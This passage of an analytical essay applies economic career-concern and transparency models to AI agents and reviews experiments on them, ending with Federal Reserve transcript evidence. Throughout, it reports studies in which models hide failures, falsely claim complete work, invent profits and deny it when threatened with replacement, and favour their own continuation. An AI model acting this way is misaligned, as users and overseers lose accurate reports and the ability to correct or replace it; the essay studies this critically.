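Stein also warned that the problem is hard to detect, because managers cut spending that accounts don't clearly show rather than visible spending, such as a new factory. A coding agent would do something similar if it delivered a feature quickly by neglecting rare cases that its user was unlikely to try until later.

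### When a hidden failure looks like a success

Stein's investors know how much every manager borrows, so they can correct for it exactly. An evaluator can't correct individual reports this way if a hidden failure looks just like a success.

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, able agents succeed 90% of the time and weak agents 60%. If all of them hide their failures and the evaluator discovers half of those failures, an apparent success raises her probability that an agent is able from 0.5 to 0.54, compared with 0.60 if every agent were honest. A failure that she discovers or the agent admits lowers it to 0.20. An agent that has just failed can therefore expect her probability to be 0.20 if it admits the failure and 0.37, on average, if it hides it.

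Perceived ability still averages 0.5 across all tasks, so agents as a group gain nothing from hiding their failures. Able agents lose because their real successes count for less. The evaluator also learns less about every agent. An agent that cares only about looking able will hide a failure even with only a small chance of getting away with it. The evaluator can deter this only by punishing the concealment as well as the failure.

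The user also has to notice the problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) listed problems from users' Reddit posts, including agents that misrepresented what they had done. They then asked 73 experienced users about these problems, and the ones users considered most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice.

### Concealment without a threat

AI agents often hide failures even when their instructions contain no threat or promise. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, using instructions without explicit pressure. In one group of tasks, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file that it couldn't open. On average, 62.5% of answers didn't disclose this, with a range from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

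When asked to download a document that didn't exist, the models invented one and saved it without any indication that it was fake in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 never did this in these tasks, because it labelled its substitutes as synthetic. But it failed to disclose the unreadable file 62.5% of the time, so a model can be open about one kind of failure and not another.

Models concealed some failures because many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to mention a problem. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models that had often concealed failures, their non-disclosure rates fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but they still concealed problems in 25–50% of cases. An agent hiding failures to protect its reputation would have less reason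 to disclose them just because it had more room to write.

Newer models also misreport work they could have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The agents could open every file, and each set fit within a model's context window. The prompts contained no threats and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. They also planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would report them.

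| Review | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete but claimed to be complete | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Incomplete and didn't mention the gap | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention what was missing. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work. More reviews were complete when agents had to share the work with subagents, which are copies working under them, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

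These figures give a user little reason to believe an agent that says its review is complete. Even if every agent that completed its review had said so, only 47% of such claims would have been true. An evaluator who ranked agents by the defects they found would also have put those that honestly reported incomplete work last, partly because many of those reports came from the proof-reading task, where the defects were harder to find.

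The rates come from demanding tasks and probably overstate the problem in routine work. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they tested only five scenarios.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look complete. On an easy task, a model that claims to have finished usually has. Longer or more tedious work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little. If the evaluator can't tell the difference, training reinforces the false claim. Alternatively, the model may have done the work whenever it claimed to during training, so nothing taught it to care about the work itself. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed an earlier model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then began rewarding admissions of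 failure in training, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

In both explanations, training favours looking successful, and a model can hide failure without reasoning about whether anyone will use it again. Guo and colleagues tested how a task's wording affected concealment, but neither they nor Smyth and colleagues tested whether training caused it. Smyth and colleagues also didn't try to establish intent, and some of their agents may simply have lost track of what they had read.

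### A financial agent facing dismissal

The agent in *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did have an explicit stake. A model acted as the financial manager of a fictional company and reported its profit to the board each year. The model was told that the board would keep it if the company made a profit but replace it after consecutive losses, and that nobody would monitor what it did with the raw financial data. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

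The researchers ran the five-year sequence five times with each of four models. The table shows in how many of the five runs the agent reported an invented profit:

| Year | True result | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | Loss | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
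| 2024 | Loss | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The agents also often changed the underlying records. When the researchers later asked about this, GLM-4.5 admitted it, but the other three models denied it even when shown evidence.

This is good evidence that these models could falsify accounts and lie about it without being told to, but weaker evidence that the threat was the reason. Every run included the threat, so Lu and colleagues report no loss year without it for comparison. The profitable years can't serve as that comparison because the agent had nothing to hide in them. An agent with no job at stake might also have invented some profits, since the agents in Guo and colleagues' experiment invented whole documents.

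The models' written reasoning links the falsification to the threat. In the published examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that showing a profit would let it keep its job, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it would otherwise have been decommissioned. But the instructions read like the start of a story about a tempted employee, so the models may only have been playing a role.

Five runs are also too few to compare the models. A model that invented a profit half the time would have about a 19% chance of doing so in at least four of five runs. The three loss years aren't independent evidence either. Each run was one continuous conversation, so an agent that had invented a profit in 2022 had that lie to protect in 2023.

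Even if the threat caused the false reports, it wasn't a career concern in the economists' sense. A loss is weak evidence of the ability of whoever adds up the figures, and an able accountant would report it correctly. The board's rule tied the agent's future use directly to the company's profit, much as Prendergast's pay rule ties a worker's pay to agreement.

Lu and colleagues also added a second threat, that the agent would lose its position if it failed to act fairly. GLM-4.5 then stopped inventing profits, but Gemini 2.5 Pro invented them in all five runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 in four and Qwen3-235B in one.

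The same paper includes a much larger multiple-choice test, SurvivalBench, with 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI system can act ethically and probably be shut down, or preserve itself by doing harm. The researchers asked 20 models for one choice to show to users and another that reflected "inner thoughts" nobody else would see. GPT-5 Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its private ones. Because the researchers asked for two sets of thoughts and called only the hidden ones true, a model may invent a contrast between them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 68% of the time and almost never chose the harmful option in private. Every dilemma includes a threat to the system's survival, so this test can't isolate the effect of a threat either.

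### Changing only the threat

A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and add or remove the threat. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) came close, although it measured harmful choices rather than hidden failures. Agents chose memes to post about news events and earned points, called karma, for popular posts. Some memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs or presented invented claims as fact, and the instructions warned that such posts might be removed.

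In the most controlled part of the study, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B faced the same 33 events under different instructions. The table shows how each change affected the share of harmful memes they chose:

| Change in the instructions | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to maximise karma | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Use threatening language alone | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
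| Raise the karma target, without a removal rule | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Remove agents that miss the target, stated calmly | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Add aggressive wording to the removal rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

The removal rule raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. This is the most direct evidence here that a stake in continued use can change what a model does, and that a concrete rule may matter more than a threatening tone. The size of the effect is uncertain because the interval almost reaches zero. In another test with the same three models, adding the rule made a 20-point difference.

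The rule didn't make the agents better at protecting their future. After accounting for the risk of removal, the best harmful meme earned on average about half as much karma as the best harmless one. Sakib and colleagues think the agents, who didn't know the exact rewards, overestimated how well provocative posts would do.

Another comparison bears more directly on concealment. The researchers replayed the same events under full pressure, but had the model advise a client instead of investing for itself. As advisers, the models recommended harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points on average, but when they did, they were 12.6 points more likely to mention harm or risk in their written reasoning. This could mean that having its own stake makes a model less open. However, an adviser has an ordinary reason to warn a client about risks, and the samples were tiny. Gemini 3 Flash, which showed the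 largest change, mentioned harm or risk in 4 of 9 harmful choices as an investor and 11 of 16 as an adviser.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) measured false reporting directly but didn't isolate the threat of replacement. It tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a neutral version and one that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. In tasks where the agent had to use tools and report the outcome, these additions raised the average rate of deceptive reports from about 10% to 51%.

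Incentives, such as rewards or a better ranking, produced the highest rate in eight of the nine models. Pressure produced the lowest rate in the seven models not made by DeepSeek. Each kind of addition had its own set of tasks, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than from agents responding more to promises than to threats. The pressure category also includes deadlines and other penalties, not just warnings of replacement.

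Some of the added text comes close to requesting a false report. In one published example, the agent can't retrieve a file, and the added sentence says that users can't review the files and that the agent should "just return the download location". An agent that makes up a location may be obeying this instruction rather than protecting itself.

Without such additions, the models differed widely. In long tasks where the facts changed along the way, Claude Opus 5 gave deceptive reports in 58% of the neutral versions and Grok 4.5 in only 3%. With the additions, the rate rose to 83% for Claude Opus 5 and nearly 100% for Grok 4.5, so how honest a model was under neutral instructions poorly predicted how honest it would be under pressure.

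But more pressure doesn't always produce more deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, a conflict and an opportunity one at a time. Deceptive reports fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The combination may have made it too obvious that the tasks invited deception. An experiment that uses a dramatic threat could therefore produce little concealment even if a quiet remark about who gets the next job would produce a lot.

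## Which assumptions of the models hold for AI agents

The manager in Holmström's model values her future pay and understands how her current results will affect it. Neither she nor her employers know how able she is. She would rather exert less effort, and each new employer can see her record from earlier jobs. Any of these conditions may fail to hold for an AI agent, and sometimes the agent's developer meets a condition that the agent doesn't.

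### Caring about later use

An agent that gives no weight to the future has no career concern. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI consultant of this kind. A human consultant may want a project to succeed because it will look good on a résumé, but the AI consultant's payoff depends only on its conversation with the user. It may still have reason to seem helpful, and so to act like a yes-man.

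This model fits a chatbot better than an agent that works for the same user for months. Researchers have also found that many language models make choices that favour their own continued use. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models by giving them the benchmark scores of a system already in use and of a slightly better replacement. Each model judged 1,000 such pairs twice, once as the old system and once as the replacement. The study measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system but switching when it played the replacement. This rate exceeded 40% for 13 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

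A model that simply argues for whichever side it is given would produce the same pattern. Migliarini and colleagues accept that their measure captures choices, not motives. Instructions also had a large effect. Telling one version of Qwen3-30B to put the company's interests first cut the rate at which it favoured itself in this way from 76.6% to 48.3%. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged real rivals under its own name, it accepted replacement at least half the time by nearly all of them, including some with lower scores.

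Other evidence suggests that these preferences depend on how a model describes itself and its situation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on descriptions of themselves that included no preferences or goals could make them more protective of themselves in hypothetical choices. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports a simulation in which two agents were about to run out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about six trials of each kind, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

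Even an agent that firmly wants to stay in use has a career concern only if it also believes that its use depends on how competent it looks. None of these experiments tested whether agents believe this.

### Connecting today's work with tomorrow's

Models can respond to a reputation system when someone explains its rules. In the simulated market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, agents normally earned a flat fee, so good work benefited them only through later jobs. As the researchers made clients care more about price relative to reputation, agents built on GPT-5 lowered their bids from 91% of the client's budget to 67%. When a prompt told them to think about their own skills, their rivals and the long run, they lowered their bids from 93% to 62%. Agents with that prompt also invested more in their skills when clients cared more about reputation.

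Reputation still left much room for improvement. When the researchers tied each payment to the quality of the work, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. The agents may have underestimated the value of a good reputation, or the market may have rewarded it too little. Either way, the simulation gave the agents their stake in reputation, so the results show what models can work out but not what motivates them.

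### What each side knows about ability

Zhang and colleagues expect clients to be most uncertain about an agent when it is new, since benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to real work. Erratic performance prolongs the uncertainty. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents which found that, over 18 months, their reliability from one run to the next had improved less than their accuracy. This inconsistency resembles a larger variance of luck in Holmström's model. Each result is then weaker evidence of ability, so the career incentive starts out weaker but also fades more slowly.

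A rating system can also maintain uncertainty about an agent's ability by giving less weight to old evidence. In one version of the simulated market, each new result reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 15%. After ten more jobs, a result had only a fifth of its original weight. The rating therefore never settled, and an agent always had something to gain from its next job, as in Holmström's model of changing ability.

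Holmström also assumed that the agent knows no more about its ability than the market does. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that an agent usually knows more, because it can test itself in private. But current evidence suggests that models know little about their own abilities. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks and then asked fresh copies of each model to judge the finished work. The table shows the average results:

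| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A client could have estimated each model's overall ability more accurately by counting its past successes than the model's own copies did. The copies rated a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copies that saw only the task, before anyone had attempted it, scored between 53% and 64%, but the sample was too small to establish that they were better. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the copy judging it more confident that the attempt succeeded.

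Working on a task doesn't reliably help a model predict whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every step of a coding task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten were clearly better at predicting success at the end than at the start. The newest models in these two studies are about a year old, so current ones may predict their own success better.

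Holmström's assumption of equal ignorance is therefore fairly reasonable for these AI models, though less so for their developers, who can run private tests. In the herding models, an agent that doesn't know whether it is able tends to copy others, while one that knows it is able may contradict them to prove it. An AI model with poor self-knowledge would therefore be more likely to copy than to contradict, if it had a career concern.

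### Whether effort costs anything

An agent's effort mainly uses computing power, but the agent often doesn't control how much it can use. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models 240 times on 60 tasks. Wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success. The models may already have been working as hard as they could, or they may have ignored the promised incentives. There could also have been too few runs to detect a modest effect. A policy that adjusted the resources the models received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

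There is some evidence that models act as though they disliked dull work. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks that they then had to perform. They chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. A career concern could give such a model a reason to do dull work properly, although the experiment measured which tasks models chose, not how carefully they did them.

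Wang and colleagues also found that models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. This looks like the caution of Holmström's manager, but a trained habit of pleasing users would have the same effect.

### Many copies with one name

A person has one career, but thousands of copies of a model may work under the same name at once. Suppose nine copies each do one job, with all precisions equal to 1. An evaluator who pools the nine results gives each a weight of 1/10. One more unit of effort by one copy therefore raises the shared estimate of ability by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an agent working alone.

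This is worth 0.09 to a copy that cares only about its own job next week, compared with 0.45 for the agent working alone. But the better estimate benefits all nine copies, so a copy that cares about them all gains 0.81. Sharing a name can therefore lower or raise the career incentive by 80%. A selfish copy also gains 0.81 if it expects the other eight to make the same choice, because all nine outputs then rise together.

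*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a related problem among people. Outsiders see each member's past behaviour only imperfectly, so they also judge her by her group's behaviour. Suppose a client has a 50% chance of finding out if a member has cheated. If 20% of the group have cheated, a member with no known offences has a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89, of being honest. That probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, if 80% have cheated.

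If clients hire only people they think are probably honest, an honest member of the second group gets no work. She then has no reason to stay honest, and her dishonesty helps keep the group's reputation bad. Tirole showed that new members can suffer in this way for the misconduct of people who left long ago.

Tirole's model concerns honesty, but a reputation for ability can be shared in the same way. Users' doubts about one version of a model may carry over to the next, and good work by one copy does little to remove them. A developer can escape a bad reputation more easily than Tirole's group because it can retrain every copy at once, but users still have to notice the improvement.

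Copying also lets a successful agent take more of the work. In the simulated market, the more jobs an agent could do at once, the larger the share that went to the agents with the best reputations. Work was also more concentrated when there were fewer types of job. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent takes everything, was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. When most of the work goes to a few agents, the others have more reason to gamble or to try to stand out.

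### Resets, fresh names and new versions

An agent's record gives it a reason to behave well only if it can't leave the record behind. *Tempting the Agent* points out that a high rating is worth more when it rests on a long history, so an agent with a long history has more to lose by abandoning its name. The loss also depends on how quickly the agent can rebuild its reputation and how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity.

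Letting failed agents return under new names also harms genuine newcomers. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, 200 agents, half of them able, each did one task, and only 10 of the 50 that failed were able. Suppose those 50 return under new names alongside 50 genuine newcomers, of which 25 are able. Evaluators can't tell the two groups apart, so they should give every new name a 0.35 probability of being able. This raises the estimate for the failed agents from 0.2 and lowers the estimate for the genuine newcomers from 0.5.

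Su treats the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to future payoffs, as a property of the software around a model. Memory, a lasting account and a record of service raise it, while a reset or replacement lowers it to zero. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each success. If it shirks, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it works hard, it succeeds 90% of the time, but the effort lowers its payoff by 0.4. It therefore earns an average of 0.5 by working hard and 0.6 by shirking. But if its principal will stop paying it for good after its first failure, an agent that values the future enough will work hard.

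Under Su's formula, an agent works hard only if its discount factor is at least (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6, or about 0.17. But the formula assumes that shirking always ends the payments and hard work never does. With the success rates in the example, the agent needs a discount factor of about 0.42. An agent with a discount factor of zero shirks in either case.

An agent that forgets everything after each session could still have career concerns, because its reputation depends on what evaluators remember. It could want good ratings for the sake of later copies. But unless someone told it how evaluators currently rated it, it couldn't adjust its behaviour to its reputation, for example by gambling when it was about to be dropped.

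There are hints that models treat a successor as a continuation of themselves. When Migliarini and colleagues described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, the rate at which Qwen3-30B favoured itself fell from 76.6% to 67.9%. In a version that reasons at length, it fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, but the 33.2% figure had a standard deviation of about 15 points across runs. With real products, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%, although Claude had the stronger benchmark results. This could reflect loyalty to a product line or a sensible guess that a system from the same family would be easier to switch to.

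### When the developer has the career

An AI developer meets most of the assumptions that an AI model may not. It wants revenue next year, it pays for computing power, and its name outlasts any one version of the model. Its career concern could conflict with the AI model's, because the developer profits when customers move to its newest model, while a model that cared about its own continued use would want them to stay.

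Researchers disagree about how far reputation will discipline AI agents. Zhang and colleagues call it a "disciplining force" and expect it to remain one in markets for AI labour. They argue that clients will still be unsure how able an agent is and what it did on the job, and so will rely on its record. The agent in their model maximises its payments minus its costs over all future periods, with later periods discounted.

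Cheong and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They compare AI agents with brokers and lawyers, who are governed by American agency law and stay loyal to their clients partly because they could lose their income, reputation or freedom. AI agents, they write, "have no reputational capital to protect", so the threat of liability can't deter them. Deciding which company to hold responsible is also hard, because the companies that train the model, host it and develop the application all shape what the agent does.

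These positions differ mainly over whether an AI agent has a reason to protect its reputation, meaning the record that determines who uses it. An agent can have such a record without having any reason to protect it. Zhang and colleagues build the reason into their agent's objective, while Cheong and colleagues assume that it is absent. Neither assumption will be right for every agent, because developers can choose whether to train or instruct an agent to maximise its future earnings.

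The argument in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) concerns systems in which a supervising agent gives work to subagents, and it doesn't rely on reputation. The supervisor doesn't see everything the subagents have read, and the subagents' explanations may leave out how they reached an answer. Rauba and colleagues argue that the subagents may also have goals of their own, citing experiments in which models acted against their principals when threatened with replacement.

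In one example of a remedy, a mine owner can't see how hard a miner works. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes the miner work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money. Hidden information is common in systems of AI agents, but it creates a principal–agent problem only if a subagent wants something that conflicts with its task. Even then, a bonus solves the problem only if the subagent wants the bonus.

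### Tests for a career motive

Besides a career concern, trained habit, sensible deference and imitation of people can each make an agent agree with an evaluator. These explanations predict different responses when an experimenter changes the agent's prospects but not the evaluator's knowledge of the question:

| Change | Career concern | Trained habit | Sensible deference | Imitation of people |
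|---|---|---|---|---|
| More future jobs depend on the evaluator | More agreement | No change | No change | More, if the prompt resembles a workplace |
| The evaluator already knows the agent's ability well | Less | No change | No change | Hard to predict |
| The reader has no say over future jobs | Ordinary level | No change | No change | Less |
| Everyone knows that this is the last job | Ordinary level | No change | No change | Less, as in people |

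"Ordinary level" here means the amount of agreement that the other causes produce on their own. The same comparisons would work for caution, overconfidence or hidden failures.

Several experiments have examined how models behave as a last period approaches, but they concerned cooperation, not perceived ability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model knew there would be ten rounds. A player who cooperates only to encourage future cooperation should stop in the last round.

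In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar games. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Gemini's result shows that some models can change their behaviour when the future no longer matters. But the prisoner's dilemma is a textbook example, so Gemini may have been repeating an answer from its training data.

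*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. A model with 32 billion parameters contributed more to a common pool when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt identified the last round, the model kept contributing its usual amount in nearly every condition. It seems to have associated open-ended games with cooperation without working out what each round was worth. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the players never learned when the game would end, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the fifteenth and last round. A test therefore has to tell the agent which period is the last.

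Researchers have also varied whether others learn what an agent did. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models consistently defected in a game with a fixed end and no gossip, while all of them cooperated at least sometimes when gossip was public and the game had no fixed end. Because both the gossip and the game's length changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. *CoopEval* (2026) found that information about a player's reputation sustained cooperation significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. The models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no history.

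The Confidence Game comes closer to testing a career concern about ability, because it varied how much the next fee counted, but its prompt told the model to maximise its fees. The experiment with off-the-record statements varied the audience, but the careers at stake belonged to fictional characters. Neither these experiments nor the cooperation games isolated the effect of the evaluator's uncertainty about the agent's ability. That uncertainty most clearly distinguishes a career concern from a general wish to please.

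An experimenter could tell a model how many of its earlier results the evaluator had seen, and vary that number. With all precisions equal to 1, a new result moves the evaluator's estimate by 1/2 if she has seen none and by 1/10 if she has seen eight. An agent with a career concern should therefore have a fifth as much reason to distort its work in the second case. A model imitating an anxious employee would have no obvious reason to follow these proportions, especially if the prompt described the stakes in plain numbers and never mentioned a job. The work should matter equally to the user in both cases, so that the model has no other reason to take less care.

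A last-period test also has to specify whether the copy, the version or the product is ending. A copy that will never run again may still act to benefit its version, and a version about to be retired may still act to benefit the product. An experimenter could tell some agents that only their copy will stop, others that their version will be retired, and the rest that the product will close. If the distortion disappeared only among agents told that the product would close, the model would be behaving as though the career at stake were the product's.

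## Changing what evaluators see and reward

A principal who can't stop an agent from wanting to look competent can still change what evaluators see and reward, but showing them more of the agent's work doesn't always help. Holmström proved in 1979 that extra information about an agent never leaves a principal worse off if she can tie pay to everything she observes. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied an agent that has no such contract and works for its reputation. Seeing the results of this agent's decisions helps the principal, but seeing the decisions themselves can hurt her.

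### Seeing the result and seeing the action

Prat's main example can be applied to a coding agent. A program has a bug that is equally likely to be in its database code or its display code, and the agent can change only one of them. The agent is equally likely to be able or weak, and doesn't know which it is. An able agent always diagnoses a database bug correctly, but is right about a display bug only half the time. A weak agent is right half the time wherever the bug is. On average, an agent that follows its diagnosis fixes the bug 62.5% of the time.

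If the user sees only whether the program works afterwards, success raises the agent's perceived ability from 0.50 to 0.60, and failure lowers it to 0.33. (Prat gives 0.4 for the second figure, but Bayes' rule gives 0.33, and the conclusion is the same with either.) The diagnosis is more likely to be right than wrong, so the agent does best to follow it.

Now suppose the user also sees which code the agent changed, and assumes that it followed its diagnosis. The agent's perceived ability then depends on both:

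| | Bug was in the database | Bug was in the display |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changed the database code | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Agent changed the display code | 0 | 0.50 |

Changing the database code never makes the agent look worse and sometimes makes it look much better. An agent whose diagnosis points to the display has a two-thirds chance of being right, but it can expect a reputation of 0.33 if it acts on the diagnosis and 0.56 if it changes the database code. It therefore changes the database code every time. The user gets a working program only half the time, and once she understands what the agent is doing, she learns nothing about its ability.

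The problem disappears if able agents are good enough at recognising both kinds of bug. In this example, an able agent's diagnosis would have to blame the database for no more than 25% of display bugs, instead of 50%. The user could then learn more about the agent's ability by watching its choices, without changing what it does.

If the problem remains, the user should promise not to look at the agent's choices, but that promise will be hard to keep. Once the agent has acted, looking can only tell her more, and Prat found that she would gain most from looking in the cases where she should have promised not to. Prat also found that only the fear of visible failure deters this kind of conformity. The more reliably evaluators see results, the more of an agent's choices they can safely watch, so it makes sense to keep a decision private until they can see how it turned out.

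Prat cites possible evidence from Lakonishok and colleagues, who found that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund clients question managers about their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The argument also applies to people who take advice from AI. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which experts with poor judgement ignore an AI system's correct advice to avoid looking unskilled, since skilled experts rely on their own judgement. Hiding whether an expert followed the advice reduces this pressure, and so does hiding the system's reasons from the expert. Experts who can't see the reasons have to consider that the advice may rest on something they missed. Even skilled experts then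 follow it more often, which makes following it less embarrassing. These results are theoretical, and hiding the reasons also prevents experts from checking them.

### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts changed

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provides the best-known test of these ideas. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993 they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish future ones, in both cases after a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

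In a 2008 study, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after the discovery and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. They measured disagreement by what members said in discussion, because the formal votes were nearly always unanimous or close to it. But the economy also changed over these years, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of those changes from that of the transcripts.

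*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) analysed the text of the meetings from four years before the discovery to four years after it, using the 19 members serving at the time. After the discovery, the average member asked 29.4% fewer questions and made 15.7% fewer statements in the discussion of policy, but spoke 29.9% more words and cited 44.6% more numbers. Members seem to have talked to one another less and read out more prepared material.

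To isolate career concerns, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Evaluators know less about newcomers, so the transcripts should have affected them more, while a change in the economy should have affected everyone in the same meeting. The table shows how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the discovery:

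| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48.1% | +77.8% |
| Statements made | −6.4% (not significant) | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | −3.3% (not significant) | −52.1% |
| Overlap with colleagues' topics, on one measure | −7.0% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy, but in the policy discussion they have to respond to the chairman's proposal on the spot. Newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the economic discussion, which fits Holmström's prediction that a more closely watched agent works harder. In the policy discussion they spoke less often and kept closer to what others were saying, which fits Prat's prediction.

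The evidence is weaker for dissent than for participation. The 3.5% effect lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues used a more detailed model of the text. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent, although the estimate was in the same direction. Across the whole committee, the predicted chance of agreement did not rise.

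The evidence on preparation also has a weakness. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis using a false date for the discovery, October 1990. With that date, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost as much as after the real discovery, although the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. In the policy discussion, their use of numbers appeared to fall by 27.4%, also not significant, so the 77.8% rise after the real discovery is more convincing.

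Hansen and colleagues then measured whether the topics a member raised at one meeting came up more in others' remarks at the next. By this measure, newcomers' influence over Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the method. They conclude that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. But a topic can spread without being important, and the researchers don't claim that monetary policy improved.

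One recommendation is to choose arrangements that encourage preparation without discouraging debate. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, for example, argued freely on the first day of its meetings and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

### Penalising what a model writes

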